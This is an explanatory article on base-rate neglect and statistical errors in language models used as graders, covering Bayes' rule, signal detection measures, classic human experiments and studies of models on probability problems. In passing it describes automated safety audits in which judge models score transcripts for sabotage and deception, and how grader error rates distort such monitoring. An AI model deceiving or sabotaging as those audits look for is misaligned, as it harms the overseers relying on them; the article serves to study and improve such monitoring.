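# Base-rate neglect and statistical reasoning failures in language models used as graders

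## Graders, base rates and Bayes' rule

Base-rate neglect is the mistake of giving too little weight to how common something is when judging a particular case. A doctor makes it by treating a positive test for a rare disease as near-proof of illness, when healthy patients so outnumber sick ones that most positive tests come from healthy people. Psychologists have studied the mistake in people for decades. It is now a concern for language models too, because developers use them to grade other AI systems' outputs, and in safety work the behaviour they are looking for is often rare.

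A grader is a language model prompted to judge an output, a conversation or a case. Research papers mostly call it an "LLM judge", and the practice "LLM-as-a-judge".

### What a grader receives and returns

The grader receives an item and a rubric, a written statement of what to look for. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives typical prompts. In one, the grader writes out its reasoning and then gives a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In another, it sees two responses and decides which is better, with a tie allowed. A third format adds a reference answer, which helps when the grader may not know the facts. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines the grader more abstractly as a function from an item and an evaluation context to a result, which can be a score, label, ranking, preference or written rationale. The context can include instructions and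 demonstrations, which are earlier items with their verdicts.

The context matters most for base rates. It includes statements such as "about 2% of these conversations contain deception" and any earlier verdicts left in the prompt. Designers also decide what to leave out of it. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) used a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, to sort other models' responses into six kinds of behaviour, including refusal and compliance. The grader saw each response without the system prompt behind it, so that the label would reflect what the other model had done and not what the prompt had asked for.

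The arithmetic of base rates is simplest when a transcript either contains the bad behaviour or doesn't, and the grader either flags it or doesn't. Picking a cut-off turns a 1-to-10 score into this kind of yes-or-no verdict.

Graders are cheaper and faster than human readers, and early results encouraged their use. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a finding that strong graders agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time on general chat tasks. It also cites a study in which two small graders gave highly repeatable results that correlated only weakly with human panel ratings, so a repeated verdict is poor evidence that the verdict is right.

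Safety evaluation depends on graders mainly because of the volume of transcripts to score. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source toolbox of alignment tests that it has used in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. An "auditor" model simulates a scenario and converses with the model under test, and a "judge" model then scores the transcript for misaligned behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute made Petri a major part of how it tests whether models tend to sabotage AI research. The nonprofit Meridian Labs now develops the tool, and its *Inspect Petri* documentation lists over 170 built-in starting scenarios.

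The effect of a grader's errors depends on how its scores are used. In Anthropic's original description of Petri, researchers use the scores to find transcripts worth reading, and a researcher who reads a flagged transcript can catch a false flag. But automated results also go into headline comparisons. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) calls it the company's most aligned model to date on its automated behavioural audit. OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Having people read every transcript is hardly practical at that scale, so a grader's errors carry over into such comparisons unless someone corrects for them.

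### Base rates and error rates

The base rate, or prevalence, of a property is the share of cases in a stated population that have it. If 20 of 1,000 transcripts contain some bad behaviour, the base rate of that behaviour in the set is 2%. The population has to be stated because the same behaviour might appear in 2% of a set of audit transcripts, in far fewer ordinary conversations, and in exactly half of a benchmark designed to be balanced.

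Suppose the grader flags 90% of the bad transcripts and passes 95% of the good ones. Its verdicts would then be as follows.

| | Grader flags | Grader does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad behaviour present | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Bad behaviour absent | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, which machine-learning papers usually call recall, is the share of actual positives that the grader flags, 18 out of 20, or 0.90. Specificity is the share of actual negatives that the grader leaves unflagged, 931 out of 980, or 0.95. The false positive rate is one minus the specificity, or 0.05. Sensitivity and specificity both describe how the grader performs on cases whose true status is already known.

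Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged cases that are true positives. Here it is 18 out of 67, or about 27%, so nearly three in four flagged transcripts are false positives. The apparent rate, the share of all cases that the grader flags, is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. It would be 5% even if no transcript contained the behaviour.

If the same grader is given 1,000 transcripts of which 500 are bad, it flags 450 of the bad ones and 25 of the others, and its precision rises to about 95%. Its sensitivity and specificity are the same as before, so the rise comes entirely from the change in the mix of cases.

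*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of AI agents that keep a memory across tasks, shows this pattern in a real grader, which it checked against reference labels on several datasets. On one measure, for a dataset of 252 cases from a registrar's office, the grader caught every violation, but its precision was only 0.29 because it raised 42 false flags. Those figures imply about 17 real violations, a base rate near 7%.

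Papers on graders differ in which class they call positive. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a benchmark for safety graders, treats "unsafe" as positive, so its recall measures how many unsafe responses a grader catches. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, treat "correct" as positive, so their sensitivity measures how often a grader recognises a correct answer, and their specificity measures how often it catches an incorrect one. From here on, "positive" means that the bad behaviour is present.

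### Bayes' rule

The prior is the probability of a claim before the evidence about the particular case comes in, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. Bayes' rule gives the posterior. Write $B$ for "this transcript contains the bad behaviour" and $E$ for the evidence:

$$P(B\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid B)\,P(B)}{P(E\mid B)\,P(B)+P(E\mid \text{not }B)\,P(\text{not }B)}$$

If the evidence is the grader's flag, then $P(E\mid B)$ is the sensitivity, $P(E\mid \text{not }B)$ is the false positive rate and $P(B)$ is the base rate. The example gives

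$$\frac{0.90\times 0.02}{0.90\times 0.02+0.05\times 0.98}=\frac{0.018}{0.067}\approx 0.27,$$

which is the precision again. Precision is just the posterior probability of the bad behaviour after a flag.

The same rule is easier to work with in log-odds. The odds of a claim with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. On this scale Bayes' rule is addition:

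$$\ln\frac{P(B\mid E)}{P(\text{not }B\mid E)}=\ln\frac{P(B)}{P(\text{not }B)}+\ln\frac{P(E\mid B)}{P(E\mid \text{not }B)}$$

A base rate of 2% has log-odds of −3.89. A flag is 18 times as likely on a bad transcript as on a good one (0.90 against 0.05), so it adds ln 18, or 2.89. The sum is −1.00, a probability of 27%. At a base rate of 50%, the log-odds start at zero, so the same flag raises them to 2.89, or 95%. If the grader does not flag the transcript, the log-odds change by ln(0.10/0.95), or −2.25. At a 2% base rate, this lowers the probability that the transcript is bad to about 0.2%, or 2 missed cases among 933 unflagged transcripts.

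Working in log-odds also makes neglect measurable, because the evidence adds the same amount whatever the prior. *Two base rates, two weights* (2026) puts a coefficient on the prior term in its model of a learner. A coefficient of 1 applies the base rate in full, 0 ignores it, and anything below 1 is classical neglect. The matching quantity for a grader is the base-rate weight, which is the change in the grader's log-odds divided by the change in the stated prior log-odds when the prompt's base rate changes but the item stays the same. Moving the stated rate from 20% to 80% raises the prior log-odds from −1.39 to +1.39, a change of ln 16, or 2.77. A grader whose log-odds rise by 1.39 has a weight of 0.5. A weight above 1 means that the grader relies on the stated rate more than it should.

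Bayes' rule applies twice in grading. First, the grader reads a transcript, with the text as evidence and, as the prior, whatever it assumes or has been told about how common the behaviour is. Then a person reads the grader's verdict, with the flag as evidence. Either the grader or the person can neglect the base rate, even if the other accounts for it.

### Discrimination and criterion

Sensitivity and specificity are both awkward as measures of skill, because a grader can always buy one with the other. If it flags everything, its sensitivity is perfect and its specificity is zero. Signal detection theory, which comes from the psychology of perception, separates skill from willingness to say yes. It models each transcript as yielding some amount of evidence for the bad behaviour. Bad transcripts yield more on average, but the two bell curves overlap, and the grader flags whatever exceeds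 a threshold. Let $H$ be the hit rate (the sensitivity), $F$ the false-alarm rate (one minus the specificity), and $z$ the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Then

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\frac{z(H)+z(F)}{2}$$

Discrimination, $d'$, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in units of their spread. The criterion, $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. A grader with a positive $c$ needs strong evidence before it flags a case, while one with a negative $c$ flags on weaker evidence. The grader in the example has $z(0.90)=1.28$ and $z(0.05)=-1.64$, so $d'\approx 2.93$ and $c\approx 0.18$. It separates the cases well and is slightly biased against flagging.

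Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, mixes the two quantities. On a balanced test set, a grader that flags 75% of the bad transcripts and 25% of the good ones is 75% accurate, and so is a grader that flags 98% of the bad and 48% of the good. The first has $d'=1.35$ and a neutral criterion, so its problem is that it doesn't tell the cases apart well. The second has $d'=2.10$ and $c=-1.00$. Moving the second grader's threshold to the midpoint would raise its accuracy to about 85%, but no such adjustment would help the first. When the behaviour is rare, accuracy becomes misleading. In the 1,000 transcripts, the example grader is right 94.9% of the time, while a grader that never flags anything is right 98% of the time.

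*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines how language models decide whether a request needs a software tool. Two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had similar balanced accuracies (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.65 and 0.64. But gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many that didn't need it. The models were deciding whether to act rather than grading another system's output, but the arithmetic is the same.

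*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes a case closer to grading. In pilot work, four commercial models judged whether short German chat messages came from a person or an AI, and each model labelled at most 16% of the AI messages as AI. Their confidence ratings differed in how well they separated the two kinds of message. Laubrock computed the probability that a randomly chosen AI message receives a higher "AI" rating than a randomly chosen human one, where 0.5 is chance. For GPT-5.4-mini it was between 0.20 and 0.34 depending on the prompt, so the model ordered the messages backwards, and no threshold can correct that order. For Claude Opus 4.6 it was between 0.69 and 0.90, so the model got much of the order right but was extremely reluctant to answer "AI".

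Some safety graders lean toward flagging responses and others toward passing them. In *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on safeguards for audio-language models, human annotators and a grader labelled the same 500 responses. The grader flagged 183 of the 186 that the humans called unsafe and 43 of the 314 that they called safe. This gives $d'\approx 3.2$ and $c\approx -0.5$, meaning that the grader separated safe from unsafe responses well but leaned toward flagging. *UDHRBench* (2026), a human-rights benchmark, found that Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged compliant responses, while ChatGPT did the reverse. Such counts depend on how many violations the test set contains, so they indicate the direction of a lean better than its size.

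Accounting for the base rate changes where the grader should set its criterion but does not change $d'$. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the grader should flag a transcript only when the evidence outweighs the prior odds against the behaviour. In this model, that puts the best criterion at $\ln[(1-p)/p]/d'$ for a base rate $p$. At 2% and $d'=2.93$ that is 1.33, far stricter than the example grader's 0.18. With the stricter criterion, the grader would flag about 11 bad transcripts and 3 good ones, and miss 9 bad ones. That would be too strict for sabotage screening, where missing a bad transcript is much worse than reading a good one unnecessarily.

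Prompts also seem to act mostly on the threshold. Gupta and Tanwisuth ran 13 models under eight families of system prompt and measured how well their refusals separated unsafe requests from safe ones. Prompt family accounted for about 29% of the variance in the threshold, $c$, that other factors left unexplained, but only 8% for the separation, $d'$. All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that stressed refusing than under prompts that stressed answering. The result is only suggestive for graders, because the study measured refusals rather than verdicts and the three frontier models saw only 28 to 30 requests each.

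The formulas for $d'$ and $c$ also assume that both bell curves have the same width. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested this on three small models answering trivia questions, using the probability each model assigned to its own answer as the evidence. The widths were unequal in all 42 conditions. If that holds for graders, $d'$ will change somewhat as the threshold moves, so small differences in $d'$ between two graders with very different criteria should not be given much weight.

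### Four errors to keep apart

Complaints that a model "ignores base rates" can refer to any of four errors. A grader can make three of them, and whoever reads its results can make the fourth. Evidence of one error is weak evidence of the others.

- Failing a probability problem. Someone states the 2% base rate, the 90% sensitivity and the 5% false positive rate, asks how likely a flagged transcript is to be bad, and the model answers 90% instead of 27%.
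- Giving a stated rate too little or too much weight in a verdict. When Laubrock told models what share of the texts was AI-written, base models (fresh from pretraining) moved their log-odds by less than Bayes' rule requires, and most post-trained models (those trained further as assistants) moved theirs by more.
- Marking down other people's sound statistical reasoning. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close to Bayes' rule when estimating whether a man or a woman was the doctor, and then condemned a hypothetical person who had reasoned the same way.
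- Misreading a grader's output by forgetting how rare the behaviour is. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), an account of 21 graders at the education company MagicSchool, warns that a false positive rate of 1% is enough to swamp the real failures once these are rare: at one failure per 1,000 cases, an analyst who trusts every flag will be wrong about ten times for each time they are right.

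## Base-rate neglect in probability problems, in people and in language models

Of the four errors, failure on probability problems has been studied the longest. Psychologists gave these problems to people for about fifty years before researchers gave them to language models, and tests of the models often reuse the same problems, including the one about mammograms. The findings of the human experiments, and the criticisms of them, are therefore directly relevant to the results for models.

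Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *Evidential Impact of Base Rates*, trace concern about base-rate neglect to clinical psychology. Meehl and Rosen (1955) argued from Bayes' rule, without running experiments, that predicting rare outcomes such as suicide from fallible data was a major source of clinical error. Kahneman and Tversky (1973) reported the first controlled experiments in *On the Psychology of Prediction*.

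### Engineers, lawyers and Tom W.

In their best-known experiment, 85 people read that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and that the five descriptions on their form had been chosen at random from this set. Another 86 people read the same story with 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups saw the same five descriptions and gave probabilities for each man's profession. One of the men was Jack, a careful, conservative 45-year-old who spends his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. Participants could earn a bonus for estimates close to those of an expert panel.

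Nobody knows how strongly a taste for mathematical puzzles points to engineering, but the design makes this unnecessary. However strong the evidence is, it is equally strong for both groups and cancels out. The prior odds of engineer to lawyer are 70/30 in one group and 30/70 in the other, so the posterior odds should differ by a factor of (7/3)/(3/7), or 5.44, for every description. If the low group puts Jack at 50%, the high group should put him at 84%. The actual averages were 50% and 55%. On the log-odds scale the answers moved by about 0.20 when the prior had moved by 1.69, which is a base-rate weight of roughly 0.12. (This is only approximate, because it comes from averages over people and descriptions.)

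The participants had understood the rate, since they correctly answered 30% or 70%, depending on their group, for a man about whom they knew nothing. They also read about Dick, a capable, well-liked 30-year-old whose description Kahneman and Tversky wrote to reveal nothing about his profession. Both groups answered 50% for him, so even a description with no useful information led people to ignore the rate.

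Kahneman and Tversky attributed this to representativeness, in which people judge how closely a case resembles the typical member of a category and report that resemblance as a probability. They had tested the idea with a description of "Tom W.", an orderly, rather cold student who made corny puns. One group ranked nine fields of graduate study by how similar Tom was to the typical student in each. A second group, 114 psychology graduate students, ranked the same fields by how likely Tom was to be in them. The two rankings correlated at 0.97. The likelihood ranking correlated at −0.65 with a third group's estimates of how many students each field had. More than 95% of the psychology students thought Tom was more likely to study computer science than humanities or education, although the third group estimated that humanities and education had about three times as many students.

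The psychology students didn't even trust the sketch. They had read that it came from projective personality tests, and their median guess was that predictions from such tests would be right 23% of the time. Evidence that weak should leave the answer close to the base rate.

### The cab problem and the medical test

People make the same mistake in problems that don't involve resemblance, so resemblance can't be the whole explanation. In the cab problem, a cab is involved in a hit-and-run at night. In the city, 85% of cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says the cab was Blue, and tests under similar conditions show that the witness identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. How likely is it that the cab was Blue?

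Imagine 100 such accidents, 15 with Blue cabs and 85 with Green ones. The witness would correctly call 12 of the Blue cabs Blue, but would also call 17 of the Green cabs Blue. Of the 29 reports of a Blue cab, 12 would be right, or 41%. In odds form,

$$\frac{P(\text{Blue}\mid\text{report})}{P(\text{Green}\mid\text{report})}=\frac{0.80\times 0.15}{0.20\times 0.85}=\frac{12}{17}.$$

The cab was more likely Green, even though the witness said it was Blue. Tversky and Kahneman report that across many versions of the problem, the median and the most common answer were both 80%, which is the witness's reliability. Bar-Hillel (1977) found that 36% of people answered exactly 80% and only about 10% came close to the correct answer, 41%. Her report, *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, became a much-cited 1980 article.

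When Tversky and Kahneman left the witness out, almost everyone answered 15%. They asked another group how likely the witness was to *say* that the cab was Blue. The usual answer was again 15%, although the witness would say Blue in 29% of cases. That 29% is an apparent rate in the sense used for graders, and people had given the true rate instead.

Medical training did little to prevent base-rate neglect. Casscells and colleagues asked 60 doctors and final-year students at Harvard Medical School how likely a person who tests positive is to have a disease, if its prevalence is 1 in 1,000 and the test's false positive rate is 5%. Among 1,000 people, one is ill and about 50 healthy people test positive, so the answer is about 2%, assuming that the test never misses a case, which the question didn't state. Only 11 of the 60 gave this answer, and almost half answered 95%.

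### When people use the rate

Bar-Hillel investigated why people neglect base rates, using about 45 problems and some 1,500 people. Most were applicants answering as part of their university entrance exams, so they had good reason to try. Changing the order of the information, swapping the colours, or asking how likely the witness was to be wrong made no difference. In one problem, a witness who was 80% reliable named the rarer colour and another who was 70% reliable named the more common one. Of 27 people, 14 put the chance of the rarer colour at 55%, midway between what each witness alone would suggest, while Bayes' rule gives about 23%. These people were able to combine two uncertain sources, but they ignored how common each colour of cab was.

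She concluded that people leave out base rates because they think them irrelevant. She cites an earlier study by Lyon and Slovic in which half the participants chose the statement that only the witness mattered, even though another option gave the correct argument for using both the witness and the base rate. She argued that people rank information by how relevant it seems and ignore lower-ranked items, however informative, combining items only when they seem equally relevant. Information about the particular case ranks high, and so does anything that looks like a cause of the outcome.

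The account predicts that people will use the base rate again if it looks causal or if the evidence looks less specific. Tversky and Kahneman tested the first prediction by making the two companies equal in size and saying that Green cabs were involved in 85% of the accidents, which suggests that their drivers are reckless. Bar-Hillel tested the second by replacing the witness with a victim who had heard an intercom, which was fitted in 80% of the rarer company's cabs and 20% of the other's. In a third version, two motors run a pumping station. One caused 85% of past breakdowns, but an imperfect test implicates the other. All the versions use the same numbers, so the correct answer is 41% in each.

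| Version | Median answer | Implied weight on the base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cabs, eyewitness | 80% | 0 |
| Share of accidents, eyewitness | 60% | 0.57 |
| Share of cabs, intercom | 48% | 0.85 |
| Share of breakdowns, test on motors | 40% | 1.03 |

The last column assumes that people give the evidence its full strength and attributes the rest of each answer to the prior.

The effect varied more than the table shows. Bar-Hillel ran the motor problem with five different cover stories, all with the same numbers and format, and the median answers ranged from 38% to 75%. People usually gave a causal base rate some weight, but how much depended on details that her account could not predict, and she said she had no theory of what makes information seem relevant.

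Ajzen's experiments, which Tversky and Kahneman describe, show the causal effect in a more everyday setting. People estimated the probability that a student had passed an exam. Reading that 75% of the class had passed, rather than failed, raised their estimates by 34 percentage points, presumably because the figure implied an easy exam. When the 75% instead reflected how a researcher had picked his interviewees, the difference was 12 points.

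### Natural frequencies

Imagining 100 accidents made the cab problem easier, and there is now a large literature on this technique. In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) objected that researchers had been giving people information in the wrong format. They argued that no one can judge whether people have a procedure for Bayesian inference without specifying the form of information that the procedure is meant to handle. They proposed the natural frequency, a count of cases as one would meet them in experience.

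*The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning* gives the counts for one of its medical problems. Of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease, and 8 of these test positive. Of the 990 without it, 95 test positive. So 103 people test positive, and 8 of them (7.8%) are ill. In percentages, the same problem has a prevalence of 1%, a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 9.6%, and the solver has to multiply the last two rates by the share of people each applies to before comparing the results. The counts of 8 and 95 already include the base rate, so the solver can skip that step. Counts that start from equal groups, such as 80 in 100 sick people and 10 in 100 healthy ones, don't include the base rate, so the solver has to apply it separately.

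Researchers largely accept that natural frequencies help people solve Bayesian problems. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) reviews twenty years of studies and takes the improvement as its starting point. The cause is more disputed. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage thought that minds had adapted to counting cases, while a simpler explanation is that natural frequencies require less arithmetic. *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations, Cognitive Biases* (Araya, 2025) describes a study in which pupils in grades four to six could not solve Bayesian problems stated as probabilities. When the problems used counts, pupils did better with each grade, and the sixth-graders matched adults working with probabilities.

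Natural frequencies improve performance a lot, but from a low start. Weber and colleagues, in a paper collected in *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2019), report that only 24% of people solve natural-frequency problems. According to Araya's account of this research, one reason is that people who have had formal mathematics lessons often turn the counts back into probabilities and then get confused.

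### Conservatism, and how general the neglect is

Before Kahneman and Tversky's experiments, psychologists thought that people had nearly the opposite fault. Ward Edwards and others tested people on problems like this one. One urn holds 70% red balls and 30% blue, another holds the reverse, and a coin toss decides which urn to draw from. Twelve draws, with each ball put back, give eight red and four blue. Each red ball multiplies the odds of the mostly red urn by 7/3, and each blue ball divides them by 7/3. The four extra red balls leave the odds at (7/3)⁴, about 30 to 1, or a probability of 97%. Bar-Hillel reports that people almost always give less extreme answers to such problems than Bayes' rule requires. Edwards called this tendency to revise opinions in the right direction, but not far enough, conservatism.

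People seem to give the prior too much weight in urn problems but ignore it in cab problems. Bar-Hillel thought this contradiction came from the choice of tasks, because an experimenter can produce either result by making the evidence stronger or weaker relative to the base rate. Someone who ignores the prior in both problems and just reports the most prominent number could show both patterns. With the urns, that number might be the share of red balls in the sample, 67%, which looks too cautious. With the cabs, it is the witness's 80% accuracy, which looks too bold.

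The urn task also differs in that it measures the weight placed on the evidence. The prior odds are even, so their log-odds are zero and the weight placed on the prior can't affect the answer. An estimate that stays near 50% shows that the evidence got too little weight, but doesn't directly show how much the prior got. The two weights can vary separately, and a grader could place too little on both.

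A more basic criticism was that psychologists had exaggerated base-rate neglect. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, treated the use of base rates as a matter of degree. They argued that in the lawyer-engineer problem it depends heavily on whether people believe the description was drawn at random, because the stated rate is the right prior only if it was. Koehler (1996), in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, reviewed the literature, including the lawyer-engineer studies, and concluded that people almost always use base rates to some degree. He found that people use them more when they have learned them from experience, when they can picture them as counts, or when the rates are reliable and more informative than the evidence about the case.

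Koehler also questioned the Bayesian standard itself, because real base rates are often ambiguous or unstable and an experimenter who marks an answer wrong has usually not checked what the person was assuming. The cab problem is open to this criticism, since the share of cabs on the city's streets is the right prior only if Blue and Green cabs are equally likely to be out at night and to hit someone. In their reply, *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater? (1996)*, Thomsen and Borgida found much of his critique persuasive but thought he had overstated it, and defended both laboratory tests and the Bayesian standard as useful.

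The original findings hold after Koehler's correction. A base-rate weight of 0.12 is neglect by any reasonable standard, including Tversky and Kahneman's own definition, which covered gross underweighting. But the correction does refute the idea that people give base rates a fixed weight. The weight depends on format, on apparent causes and on the competing evidence, so a result for language models on one kind of problem should not be expected to hold for another.

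### The same problems given to language models

In *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, Talboy and Fuller (2023) gave early chatbots a mammography problem in March 2023 and again that August. ChatGPT (running GPT-3.5) applied Bayes' rule correctly in March but got the problem wrong in August. Google's Bard answered with the incidence of the disease in March but got the problem right in August. GPT-4, which they tested only in August, was also right. With only one reported answer per model and date, the reversals could reflect changes to the models or just randomness in how chatbots choose words.

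Talboy and Fuller then removed the numbers from the problem but still asked for a numerical answer, and this time all three models failed. The two GPT models answered 10%, which the paper identifies as the incidence, and Bard answered 80%, the sensitivity. People make both mistakes too. The details need some caution, because the paper gives the correct answer as 7.7%, which is below the 10% incidence, and a positive result from a useful test can't make a disease less likely. An answer of 7.7% fits the usual version of the problem, in which the incidence is 1%, not 10%.

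Talboy and Fuller's scoring of another prompt is also doubtful. The prompt described a shy, withdrawn man named Steve, and all three models picked librarian as the most likely of five occupations. Talboy and Fuller counted this as an error because the prompt stated no rates, which they took to mean that all five were equally likely. But the occupations differ greatly in size, so treating them as equally likely would itself be a kind of base-rate neglect. A good reasoner would use whatever it knew about them.

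Li and Rui (2024), in *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, ran a more careful study, repeating each question until the average answer was stable and removing information in stages. In the first stage, fifteen models attempted problems that contained every number they needed. The leading models of the time did well, outperforming both weaker models and people. The weaker models often failed because they made arithmetic errors or misunderstood the question, which are different faults from neglecting the base rate.

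The second stage was a new version of the lawyer-engineer experiment. In its scenario, psychologists had described 100 professors, either 75 computer scientists and 25 humanists or the reverse, and the model was given the description of one, Jason. The prior odds that Jason is a computer scientist are 3 to 1 in one version and 1 to 3 in the other, so the posterior odds should differ by a factor of 9. Li and Rui report the actual factor for each model and compare it with human results from Kahneman and Tversky's study and its replications. The base-rate weight is the logarithm of each factor divided by the logarithm of 9.

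| | Neutral description | Typical computer scientist | Typical humanist |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| People | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

When the description was neutral, most of the models gave the base rate full weight and did far better than people, who gave it less weight even though the description was uninformative. The same models nearly ignored the base rate when the description was stereotyped, and mostly did worse than people. GPT-4o gave a professor described as a typical computer scientist a 78% chance of being one when computer scientists made up three quarters of the pool, and a 74% chance when they made up one quarter. The weights people gave the base rate are well above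 the 0.12 found in the original experiment, which fits Koehler's claim that the neglect is usually partial.

In the third stage the models had to supply every figure themselves. They read a description of Adam that fitted agricultural and veterinary science, by far the smallest of three fields of graduate study. The models' probabilities closely followed their own ratings of how similar Adam was to students in each field, with correlations of about 0.9, and were higher for the smaller fields. When Li and Rui asked separately how likely the description was for students inside and outside a field, the models gave nearly equal figures. By their own estimates the description was almost worthless as evidence, so their answers should have stayed close to the base rates. The models neglected those rates, as the people who judged Tom W. had.

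Replacing "indicate" with "compute" in the question, or "probability" with "posterior probability", could fix the second-stage failure by making the models work through Bayes' rule step by step. In the third stage, GPT-4o did the calculation only after four successive rewrites, each prompting more strongly for Bayes' rule, and even then its inputs were unreliable. When asked directly, it estimated that the smallest field had 2% to 4% of students, but in the calculation it used figures between 10% and 30%.

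Li and Rui suspect that training on human preferences is to blame. In the usual method a reward model learns from pairs of responses, one that people preferred and one that they rejected, by minimising

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $r$ is the score given to a response to prompt $x$, $y_c$ is the preferred response, $y_r$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into a probability. Each comparison contains exactly one response of each kind, so the training rewards attention to what distinguishes them and never to how common they are. This is a conjecture, which Li and Rui did not test. Laubrock's comparison counts against it, at least for judging texts, since the base models, which had no such training, were the ones that underused the stated rate.

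Those models are now several generations old, and they answered without the long written reasoning that newer "reasoning models" produce before they reply. Araya gave reasoning models a puzzle adapted from a children's colouring book. A girl has hidden a card in one of three books, and 90% of the time she hides it in the one beside the cat. The cat says the card isn't there. The cat lies 20% of the time when the card is beside it and 10% of the time otherwise. In 100 rounds, the card is beside the cat in 90, and the cat falsely denies it in 18 of those. In the other 10 rounds, the cat truthfully denies it 9 times. So 18 of the 27 denials are lies, and the card is probably beside the cat.

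Different models sometimes reached opposite answers, and none of them spontaneously used natural frequencies. When Araya's prompts suggested counting cases, and then counting coloured blocks, the models took up the idea inconsistently and kept returning to symbols. That matters little if the goal is only to calculate, since the formula gives the same answer as the blocks. The disagreement over the answer matters more, but it comes from a single puzzle in which the models also had to work out from a list of coordinates which book was next to the cat, so a wrong answer could reflect a mistake in geometry. Vitali and Banaji found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close to Bayes' rule when guessing who was the doctor, which suggests that models of early 2025 did not fail on every such problem.

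### Memorised answers

A model may also solve the mammography problem because it has seen the problem before. The classic problems appear with their solutions in textbooks, lecture notes and web pages, the kind of text that language models learn from. Li and Rui think the leading models did so well in their first stage because the models had learned from such text to recognise the form of the exercise and put the numbers into a familiar solution. On that view, the models failed in later stages because those stages removed the cues that identified the form. The failures in Talboy and Fuller's version without numbers also fit this explanation.

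A model can also answer wrongly by recalling text it has seen. The description of Steve, a shy man whom people often guess is a librarian, comes from a famous article about human error, and many pages repeat it with "librarian" close by. A model that answers "librarian" may be judging by resemblance, as people do, or may only be completing a well-known passage. A test that uses the original wording can't show which.

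The simplest safeguard against memorised answers is to change the numbers. If 60% of the cabs are Green and 40% are Blue, the same witness makes Blue 73% likely, but a model that has memorised the original problem will still give the original answer, 41%. A correct answer shows that the model did not rely on a memorised number, though it may have memorised the method. This is less of a concern for a grader, because a method that works on any numbers is real competence at exercises, however the model acquired it. The test does not show whether the model uses the method when nothing identifies the task as an exercise.

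A stricter test changes the problem so that the standard method is wrong. Bar-Hillel designed one for people. Among young adults, 80% are married and 20% are single, and the percentage who die by suicide is three times as high among single people. Of 100 young adults who died by suicide, how many were single? The odds are (0.2/0.8) × 3, or 3 to 4, so the answer is about 43. In her sample of 37 people, 43% answered 75, ignoring the base rate. Changing "percentage" to "number" makes 75 correct, because single people then account for three times as many suicides as married people, whatever their share of the population. A model that applies Bayes' rule whenever a problem looks Bayesian would get this version wrong. Li and Rui's change of occupations and Araya's cat both guard against recall of a particular answer, but neither includes a case where the stated base rate should be ignored.

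### From exercises to grading prompts

Suppose a grader's prompt includes the sentence "about 2% of these conversations contain deception", followed by a rubric, a long transcript and a request for a verdict. A textbook probability problem would also give the sensitivity and the false positive rate and ask for a probability, but this prompt gives only the base rate. The grader has to estimate how much more likely the transcript would be if the assistant were deceptive than if it were not, then combine that estimate with the 2%. Nothing in the prompt labels the 2% as a prior or the task as a calculation.

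Li and Rui's second stage has almost exactly this form, with a stated rate, a piece of text and no likelihoods. All six models tested came from the leading group that had done well on complete exercises, and all six gave the rate less than half its proper weight when the text was suggestive. This is the best evidence here that skill at exercises does not transfer. It comes from 2024 models and a single scenario, so it shows that the gap can occur but not how large it is in current graders.

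The human experiments also suggest that graders can easily neglect base rates. A transcript is highly specific evidence, the kind that led people to neglect the base rate in Bar-Hillel's problems, and a rate given for "these conversations" is as incidental as the number of cabs in a city. A grader might make more use of the rate in "This model deceives users in 2% of its conversations", as people did with accident rates, because the sentence attributes a tendency to the model under test. Tversky and Kahneman also note that people use base rates more when they make many predictions in a row and learn the outcomes. Neither condition holds for a grader that sees each transcript in a fresh context and is never told the correct answers.

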